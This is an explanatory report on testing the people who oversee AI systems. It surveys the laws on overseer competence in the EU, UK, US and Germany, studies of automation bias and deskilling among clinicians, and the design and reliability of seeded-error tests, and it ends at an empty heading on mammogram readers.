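# Testing the people who oversee AI: employment law, privacy, unions and liability

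## What does it mean to test an AI overseer, and why would anyone require it?

An AI overseer is a person whose job includes checking what an AI system produces or does, and stopping or correcting it when it is wrong. Examples include a clinician who reviews an automated refusal of medical cover and a programmer who approves commands before a coding program runs them. Lawmakers and companies rely heavily on such people as a safeguard. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires organisations that use high-risk systems (which it calls deployers) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. McClune (2026) complains in *AI’s human in the loop means you* that nobody says exactly how to do this.

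A proficiency test assesses whether a person can do the oversight task to a set standard. Airlines and nuclear plants have long tested pilots and reactor operators this way, but the idea is new for AI overseers. No generally applicable law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to require an individual examination, so employers who test their overseers today do so mostly by choice.

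The standard for testing an overseer should follow from the purpose of the job. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary, and they judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A reviewer can therefore open and sign every file without providing effective oversight.

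### Three kinds of oversight job

Specialists often classify overseers by how closely they are involved in individual decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and looks at overall performance. Actual jobs fit these categories only roughly.

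Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, offers a clear example of a reviewer who rules on individual decisions. Its WISeR trial, which runs from 2026 to 2031, uses AI in deciding in advance whether Medicare will pay for certain services, according to ACP's *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025). Private companies run the process. When the outcome is a refusal, a licensed clinician must confirm that the request fails Medicare's criteria, according to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

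A monitor watches a system while it runs but does not rule on each output. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital's clinical safety officer, who looks for signs that a tool for reading head scans is getting worse over time. Robotaxi companies employ people in a somewhat similar role. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any moment in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The company says they do not watch the cars continuously. Instead, they answer questions sent by the cars, and a car's software can reject the answer. This job is narrower than a monitor's, but errors in it still matter. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a survey of seven companies by the Office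 of Senator Edward J. Markey, recounts the incident and reports that operators' qualifications varied from company to company, with no federal standard.

The newest job is supervising AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely by themselves, though hardly anyone has it as a job title. It falls to programmers who use tools such as Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic says they use it for an average of 20 hours a week. In its manual mode, the agent asks permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that as users gain experience, they stop approving each step and let the agent run, but also interrupt it more often.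 A test of how well someone answers permission requests would miss much of what experienced users do.

### Why an overseer's competence is in doubt

Employers usually pick overseers who already know the work, such as qualified doctors, but there are two main reasons to think a qualification isn't enough.

One is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI language models that included how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the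 doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors whose recommendations were unaltered (a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment). Since three of their six cases carried no planted error, the average probably understates how much their scores fell on the other three. The trial was small and the patients were fictitious.

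Long experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms next to suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, probably far more often than any hospital would tolerate, so the size of the drop may be different in practice.

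The other reason for testing overseers is loss of skill. People keep up their judgement by doing the work, and they get less practice once an AI system does it. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion piece from the World Economic Forum, argues that as the system improves, the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes becomes less able to do so.

That is plausible, but the field evidence is more limited than the debate's confident tone suggests. Most of it comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that after Polish clinics introduced such software, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the objections to this study: it included only nineteen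 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of detection did not decline significantly.

A newer trial, by contrast, found no significant change in experienced doctors' polyp detection. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the software was introduced and in 27.2% after it was removed. The two results may be compatible, because Budzyń's group measured unassisted work during months when the doctors were also using AI, while Pedersen's group measured it after the AI had been removed. Any loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI.

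Experiments outside medicine do show a short-term effect. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then took it away without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, those participants solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for people who never had the assistant. The session lasted only about 15 minutes, so the result is better evidence about effort and habit than about expertise lost over years.

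In Pedersen's trial, three of the six experienced doctors found fewer polyps afterwards and three found more. That spread may be the trial's most useful detail for testing, though much of it could be chance. If some people lose skill and others don't, a rule that either assumes skill loss in everyone or ignores it will be wrong about many of them, so an employer that wants to know who has lost skill has to measure it.

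### What a test could measure

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer needs four things to be effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which an exhausted or drunk overseer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. The employer provides the means to intervene, so testing the overseer cannot establish whether they are in place. The other three can be tested, and it helps to test knowledge of the system separately from the ability to notice its errors, because people can be good at one and bad at the other.

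**Knowledge of the system** covers what the AI is for, where it tends to fail and how to stop it. A written or oral exam is a good, inexpensive way to test this, but passing one proves little. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had received 20 hours of instruction, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

**Detection of errors** needs a seeded-error test, in which someone places known errors among ordinary work, or in a simulation, and counts how many the overseer catches. Anthropic commissioned a very simple one. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what, and they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the figure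 in a post promoting an automated replacement for these requests. Even with all that allowed for, it is a poor result on what should have been an easy question. (A serious version would count false alarms as well, since a tester who refuses everything catches every planted error.)

**Willingness to override** is harder to test. An overseer can see a mistake and let it stand because correcting it is slow or unwelcome. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. A test of willingness therefore has to give the overseer a reason not to override, such as a simulated queue building up behind the case. Records of how the overseer handled past cases are another source of evidence, and perhaps a better one, because people behave better when they know they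 are being tested. The pressure not to override can also be financial. The companies in Medicare's WISeR scheme earn a share of the savings from refusals that stand, so a clinician who overturns one reduces the employer's revenue, although CMS creates an opposing incentive by cutting payments for inaccurate decisions.

**Fitness to work that day** depends on health, alertness and sobriety, so a test result is out of date by the next shift. Drug and alcohol tests fall into this category, as do short alertness checks before work. Waymo requires its remote assistants to pass drug tests when they join and periodically afterwards. It also tests them for colour blindness and spatial recognition, but these are lasting traits rather than measures of fitness on a given day.

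### Testing the person or testing the arrangement

All of these tests score an individual, but the score also partly reflects the screen, the workload and the time of day. A second trial with doctors trained to use AI shows how much the screen can matter. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases, three of them with planted errors in the AI's advice. Half of the doctors also saw the AI's general accuracy record and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, and because the doctors were randomly assigned, the difference came from the display.

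Testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands as their workload grew, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether any one of them is a competent overseer. It measured the combined performance of the person, the interface and the workload, which was poor.

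Some authors think the oversight arrangement should be tested rather than the individual overseer. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evaluation. Similarly, in WISeR, CMS audits the accuracy of each company's decisions, not the ability of individual clinicians. If an arrangement fails, the deployer has to redesign it, whereas a person who fails may lose their job, possibly because of a display that somebody else chose. But a good average across overseers can hide one who misses nearly everything, which leaves the customers whose files that person reviews unprotected.

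### An insurer with 60 overseers

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI system to decide claims and employs 60 overseers to review the system's decisions. Once a year, the insurer gives each overseer a seeded-error test with 20 planted errors, such as the refusal of a claim that the policy plainly covers. Anyone who catches fewer than 16 of them (80%) fails and loses the role.

The policy's bar is demanding by the standard of the experiments, though a customer might well ask why it isn't higher. Someone who caught errors at the rate of Anthropic's testers would find fewer than three of the 20. The pattern of failures would matter as much as their number. If three of the 60 people fail, the insurer has some reason to look at those three, though how much depends on how accurate a 20-item test is. If 40 fail, the software or the size of the queue is more likely to be the cause, and removing those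 40 people wouldn't fix it.

The insurer's lawyers would have many questions. Does any law require this test, or require something that the test would help to prove? Does a check on attention or alertness count as a medical examination, which US disability law restricts? What does the insurer owe an overseer whose disability lowers the score, or a group of workers whose members fail more often than others? Motional, a robotaxi company, has already met a version of this problem. It told Senator Markey's office that all its remote operators hold US driving licences except for a few who could not get one because of a physical disability. May the insurer dismiss or demote someone because of one score, and must it first bargain with a union or consult a works council? Overseers will want to know who can see their results and whether the insurer may plant errors in their daily work without telling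 them. If an overseer who scored 15 keeps working and misses a real error, the injured customer's lawyer will ask for the test records.

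## Which laws already require overseers to be competent?

No rule that would cover the insurer's ordinary claims reviewers requires the test. Several rules do require something the test would help to prove, and a few narrower ones, mostly about driverless vehicles, come close to requiring the test itself. These rules differ a lot in who owes the duty and in whether they require training, actual competence or an assessment of competence.

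### Three articles of the EU AI Act

Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names.

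The list sets design requirements, though it would also make a decent syllabus for an overseer's exam. A provider could meet all of them and its customer could still assign an untrained temp to oversee the system. It is also awkward to make the provider responsible for automation bias, because over-reliance depends partly on workload and staffing, and the provider controls only the screen. The trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias isn't much of a safeguard either.

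Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Competence and training are listed separately, so a certificate of attendance presumably doesn't prove both. The overseer must actually have the competence, whereas many compliance duties require only reasonable efforts. The article doesn't specify what overseers must be competent to do, but the abilities listed in Article 14 are the natural candidates.

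The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each confirm it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum uses if they consider it disproportionate, and those are some of the most likely uses of these systems.

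Article 4 of the AI Act deals with AI literacy, and lawmakers weakened it this year. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that providers and deployers used to have to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who deal with AI systems. Now they must take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The recitals to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), justify the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

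The new sentence does not appear to relax the standard for overseers, though an employer might argue that it does. It limits only "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4, which covers everybody who uses AI on the company's behalf, including a marketing assistant who uses a chatbot. It would be odd to hold all of them to a fixed level. Article 26(2) covers the much smaller group whose job is to catch a high-risk system's errors. Under Recital 91 of the original Act, which isn't binding but helps with interpretation, overseers should also have an adequate level of AI literacy. A deployer therefore owes its workforce in general some effort on AI literacy, but it owes the people affected by a high-risk system an overseer who is in fact competent.

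No court can settle the point soon, because Article 26(2) doesn't apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amending law postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It postponed them by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and toys. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the same dates and attributes the delay to late standards, late guidance and national authorities that weren't ready. A system in use before the relevant date mostly stays outside the high-risk rules until someone changes its design significantly, although public authorities have a final deadline to comply.

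For the insurer, there is a more basic obstacle. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. It doesn't mention claims. An insurer that uses AI only to decide claims probably owes nothing under Article 26(2), now or in 2027, even though a wrongly refused claim can hurt a customer as badly as a wrong premium. (If it bought an AI tool to score its 60 overseers, that tool might well be high-risk.)

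### Can a deployer show competence without a test?

The EU AI Act lets deployers choose how to show that their overseers are competent. It doesn't prescribe a form of proof, and Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A deployer could point to a professional qualification, a training record, a period of supervised work or the overseer's past decisions.

A medical degree is weak evidence that a doctor will notice a particular program's mistakes. An overseer's past decisions are more useful, and deployers will already have some of the relevant records, because Article 26 requires them to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months where they control them. But a log of overrides doesn't show whether the overrides were right, or which errors the overseer missed. To find that out, someone has to re-examine a sample of the files. An employer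 that does this is already assessing individuals, but after the fact and only on the errors that happened to come up.

Guidance from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) goes well beyond the wording of the Act. It recommends that training on high-risk systems include an evaluation to check that staff have absorbed it. It also describes a "forced error" mode, which is a seeded-error test. The provider builds the mode into the system, and the deployer switches it on before launch and during training. In one example, software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another, an official must spot an aid payment that doesn't fit a family's income. The deployer then analyses the responses to judge how well people can supervise the system.

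The guide confines this mode to test environments, because planting errors in live work could cause real harm. That is sensible for insulin, but it makes the test less realistic, since overseers in a test environment will usually know or guess that someone is watching. AESIA also wants training to get special attention whenever a new version of the system arrives. If that is right, competence is tied to a version of the software, and a pass on an earlier version may be weak evidence of competence on a new one.

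The guide is not binding, even in Spain, and it predates the July amendments. AESIA presents it as a stopgap until European standards are ready, including one on human oversight that was still in development. That standard mainly concerns how providers design their systems, so it may offer deployers little guidance on choosing overseers.

For now, a deployer could comply with Article 26(2) without testing anyone, but it would need an answer if a regulator asked how it knows that a given overseer can catch this particular system's errors. It could reply, for example, that she is a qualified nurse and took the course, but that isn't a strong answer given the experiments with trained doctors.

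### Reviewers who don't count as human involvement

Unlike Article 26(2), data protection law already applies to claims. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

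Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities finalized in 2018, a company can't avoid the article just by having a person click "approve". Human oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the "authority and competence" to change the decision. Even having a person make the final decision may not be enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

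Article 22 does not separately require the insurer to employ competent reviewers, but if its reviewers are weak enough, its decisions may count as fully automated. The insurer must then qualify for one of the article's exceptions, and in most cases it must let customers obtain human intervention and contest the result.

No authority has set a numerical threshold for "weak enough", and the figure companies can get most easily, how often reviewers agree with the AI, is a poor guide. Suppose the insurer's system decides 10,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong. A careful reviewer who corrects 80 of the errors and changes nothing else agrees with the system 99.2% of the time, while one who approves everything unread agrees 100% of the time. A seeded-error test would easily tell them apart, so a company might want one for its defence even though Article 22 doesn't require it.

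In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rested on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what qualifies. The Act doesn't mention the reviewer's competence, though its wording seems to imply that a reviewer who cannot understand the output isn't meaningfully involved.

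The Act also makes ineffective human review less of a legal problem. British companies may now make most significant decisions entirely by machine, provided they tell the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A motor insurer whose reviewers turned out to be useless could therefore often rely on these rules instead. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a health insurer has more reason to care whether its reviewers count as human involvement.

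California's privacy regulations define human review most precisely. They restrict technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and a business's technology falls outside that category only if its human reviewer meets three conditions. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have authority to change the decision. An exam could establish the first condition, but the second depends on what the reviewer does with each file, so expertise alone is not enough. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

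The insurer may fall outside this rule too, because the final regulations cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and the drafters removed insurance from the list. Under a separate law that already applies to health plans in California, only a doctor or other licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may decide that a treatment isn't medically necessary. That requirement concerns medical competence, so a clinician could meet it and still be very bad at noticing the software's mistakes.

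### Operators of high-impact AI in US federal agencies

The US government's rules for its own agencies explicitly mention assessment. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, requires agencies to ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators of AI" in high-impact uses, so that operators can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. A use is high-impact, with or without a human in the process, if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to insurance.

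Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they had put this and the other minimum practices in place. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely discontinue it.

Under the memorandum, training should be specific to the system, and each agency decides how often to hold it. The memorandum sets no assessment method or pass mark, so an agency could plausibly satisfy the text with a short quiz at the end of a course. The duty also concerns "operators", who may not be the people checking the system's work. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after a written, system-specific risk assessment, though the agency must recertify the waiver each year and report it to OMB. Limited pilots and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The memorandum doesn't cover private employers, and a later administration could withdraw it without going to Congress.

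The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for allocating care in public insurance or controlling health-insurance costs, which seems to describe Medicare's WISeR trial. But private companies employ the clinicians who confirm refusals, so it is less clear whether CMS must ensure that those clinicians are assessed. CMS might also call the scheme a pilot, although six years is long for a pilot.

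### Remote operators of driverless vehicles

The most explicit rules on competence apply to people who remotely drive or assist driverless vehicles. California's earlier rules, in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, required little more than training. A manufacturer had to run a training programme and certify that each remote operator had completed enough of it to do the job safely.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. The rules distinguish remote drivers, who do some or all of the driving in real time, from remote assistants, who give the vehicle information, advice or a new goal while the software keeps driving. The DMV's *Final Statement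 of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department aligned both definitions with an engineering standard after the industry objected to its first attempt.

California DMV (2026), the text released in January for a last round of comments, sets out the requirements for remote drivers in section 227.38. The company must train each person and assess what they know about the automated driving system, the tools and the procedure for escalating a problem. The assessments must be sufficient to evaluate whether the person is ready for the specific type of task. The company may certify the person only after these steps, and the certificate covers only that type of task. The company must also keep an up-to-date list of who is certified for which types of task.

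Remote drivers must also meet conditions unrelated to the AI. They need a state permit and must have held a driving licence for the previous three years, with no more than one violation point and no blame for a crash that injured or killed anyone. Anyone convicted of drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years is ineligible. Those who operate heavy trucks must join a drug and alcohol testing programme and keep to limits on working hours. The company must immediately remove any remote driver who stops meeting the eligibility requirements.

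Each person must complete this assessment before doing the work, which none of the other rules clearly requires. But the manufacturer designs and marks the assessment and awards the certificate, while the DMV receives a course outline and a description of the training. The section sets no minimum score and no deadline for reassessing certified drivers. The duty to remove people is also less effective for lost skills than for lost licences, because a company that never reassesses its drivers won't discover that their skills have declined.

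Remote assistants are closer to overseers in the usual sense, and California now regulates them as well. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists licensing, permit and training requirements for both jobs. According to the Assembly, companies must identify their assistants to the DMV, train them and certify them for their tasks. Assistants need a valid driving licence, but it can be a foreign one, so they can work from abroad. The licence rule would apparently bar people such as Motional's few operators who cannot get a US licence because of a physical disability from assisting cars in California, even though assistants never drive.

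Certifying overseers may not ensure that a company has enough staff to answer emergency calls. According to a California State Assembly briefing, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. The briefing doesn't suggest that any assistant was incompetent, and a better exam wouldn't have shortened the wait. California has a separate requirement for this problem. Since 1 July 2026, companies must staff an emergency line well enough to answer within 30 seconds.

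Germany relies more on credentials. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" for vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas. This person can switch the vehicle off remotely or clear it to carry out a manoeuvre. The implementing regulation of 2022 requires a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, along with training on the vehicle and a driving licence. These entry requirements are stricter than California's, but an engineering degree is weak evidence that someone can judge a blocked junction from a video feed.

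The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require a licence for companies that operate vehicles with nobody in charge on board. It leaves most of the detail, including what their staff must be able to do, to regulations that aren't yet in place. The government has been aiming to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

The table ranks the rules by how much they require of the individual overseer, from most to least. Ranking M-25-21 above Article 26(2) is debatable because the memorandum sets no standard for the assessment it requires, whereas the article does require competence, though without an assessment.

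| Rule | Who owes the duty | What it asks of the overseer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California rules on remote drivers | Vehicle manufacturer | Training, individual assessment and a certificate for each type of task | Final since 28 April 2026 |
| German rules on technical supervisors | Mainly the vehicle's keeper | Technical qualification, training and driving licence | 2022 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Periodic training and assessment, with the method left open | April 2026 |
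| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Actual competence, training and authority, with no set form of proof | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California privacy regulations | Businesses that want a decision to count as human | Knowing how to interpret the output, reviewing it and having authority to change the decision | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that want a decision to count as human | Competence and authority to change the decision, according to regulators' guidelines | 2018 |
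| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisations that want a decision to count as human | "Meaningful" involvement, with no mention of competence | February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Nothing directly, except for two competent people to confirm biometric matches | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers | No specific level of AI literacy, only measures to support it | 27 July 2026 in its present form |
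| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Licensed operating companies | Left to regulations | Planned for late 2027 |

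## How accurately can an overseer's proficiency be measured?

The law mostly leaves the method of assessment open, so an employer that wants to know whether its overseers catch errors has to design its own test. The obvious choice is a seeded-error test, versions of which airports and breast-screening services have long run. Their results suggest that it can separate strong performers from weak ones, but only with far more planted errors per person than the insurer's 20.

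### Building a seeded-error test

The best source of errors to plant is the AI system's own record of mistakes. The insurer could re-examine past claims, find decisions that the system got wrong and plant similar ones. The errors should vary in type and difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI systems that review scientific papers, but its design would also work for testing people. The researchers planted four types of error, such as faulty mathematics and wrong citations, at three levels of severity from subtle to blatant. They spread the 12 combinations over three copies of each paper, so that no copy contained more than four errors, and left a fourth copy clean.

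The errors that are easiest to plant in a test may not be the ones that matter most. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may not share this weakness, but omissions are hard for anyone to spot because nothing on the screen looks wrong. An AI summary of a claim could leave out the one medical report that supports the customer, and a test made up only of wrong figures wouldn't show whether overseers notice the omission.

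A test also needs files without errors, so that it can count false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that a test must measure both whether people catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measured both in an experiment on AI-assisted writing. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors, and the experiment counted the faulty drafts that participants accepted and the correct ones that they needlessly changed.

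### Separating skill from caution

The hit rate is the share of planted errors that an overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of error-free files that the overseer flags. Both rise when an overseer becomes more willing to flag files, even if the overseer is no better at telling good files from bad.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. It assumes that each file gives the overseer some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and that the overseer flags the file if the evidence passes a personal threshold. The evidence is noisy, so some sound files look worse than some faulty ones. Skill is the distance between the average faulty file and the average sound file on this scale of evidence, while caution is the position of the threshold. The usual measure of skill is d-prime:

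d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is zero. Radiology Business reported a test in which 552 mammogram readers caught, on average, 90% of cancers and correctly cleared 76% of the other cases. These averages give a false-alarm rate of 24% and a d′ of 1.28 + 0.71, or about 2.

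Suppose one of the insurer's overseers catches 85% of errors and wrongly flags 6% of sound files, while a colleague catches 70% and wrongly flags 2%. Their d′ is almost identical, at about 2.6, so they seem equally good at recognising a bad decision. But the insurer's pass mark of 80% would usually pass the first and fail the second. The second might only need to hear that it is fine to flag a file when in doubt.

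Unfortunately d′ assumes that the evidence from faulty files varies no more than the evidence from sound ones. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that this doesn't hold for airport screeners. When 31 screeners followed an instruction to flag bags more readily, their d′ fell, although their skill had presumably stayed the same. A likely reason is that some weapons are much harder to spot than others. They recommend also calculating a second measure, which gives false alarms less weight:

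d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)], with s = 0.5

On this measure the insurer's two overseers score about 2.3 and 2.0, so they are no longer equal. Errors in claims vary in difficulty too, and nobody knows the right value of s for them. The insurer should therefore not base a decision about anyone's job on a small difference in either measure.

### Why people miss more when errors are rare

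People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% of trials did.

People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they become more cautious about reporting them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The shift toward caution was not reliably smaller in professionals, such as radiologists, than in novices. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average, though it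 probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

This is a problem for any test with many planted errors. If a third of the test files are faulty, overseers soon learn to expect errors, whereas in ordinary work perhaps one claim in a hundred is wrong. The overseer who catches 85% of errors in the test with a 6% false-alarm rate will catch only about 60% of real errors if her false-alarm rate falls to 1% in ordinary work and her d′ stays the same. The test may still rank her fairly against her colleagues, but it overstates how well she protects customers.

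Planting errors at a realistic rate would avoid this, but at 1% it takes 2,000 files to deliver 20 errors. That is practical only if the insurer plants them in live work, where it would have to intercept every fake decision before it reached a customer. (Live planting also raises questions about monitoring staff in secret, which belong to privacy law.)

### Fake weapons in airport luggage

Airports already plant fake threats in live work on a large scale. Threat image projection adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the system immediately tells them whether it was fake. If it was, they examine the bag again without the fake image.

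*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million fake threats, which appeared in 2.9% of images. It mainly examined how many fakes a screener had to see for a reliable score. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from chance. A reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, took about 100 fakes per screener as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%. For scores with consequences for the individual, the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9, which took an average of 214 and 481 fakes respectively.

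A formula known as Spearman–Brown predicts what happens when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Buser and colleagues found that the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how a test's reliability changes with its length, fitted their data well. The formula also works for shorter tests. If a test with 100 fakes has a reliability of 0.7, one with 20 fakes would have a reliability of about 0.32, so about two-thirds of the variation in scores would be due to chance.

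Screeners' scores on the fakes predicted how well they did in covert tests. In nearly 1,200 of these tests, people working for the airport tried to get prohibited items past the screeners, who caught 79% of them. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the fakes was associated with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners did better on the fakes than in the covert tests, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would stop 90% of real weapons.

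One reason may be that many of the fake images look unrealistic. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, often because the weapon lay in a tray among loose items, where no terrorist would put it. The insurer could easily make the same mistake, for example by planting absurd refusals that its real system would never produce.

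The airport's system also gave the researchers no usable record of false alarms, so they couldn't tell whether a high hit rate reflected skill or caution. The test became less informative as hit rates rose, because screeners' scores bunched together near the top. The number of fakes needed for a reliability of 0.7 increased from 93 to 189. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the fakes, since the airport was replacing as little as 10% of them a year.

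### Test sets for mammogram readers

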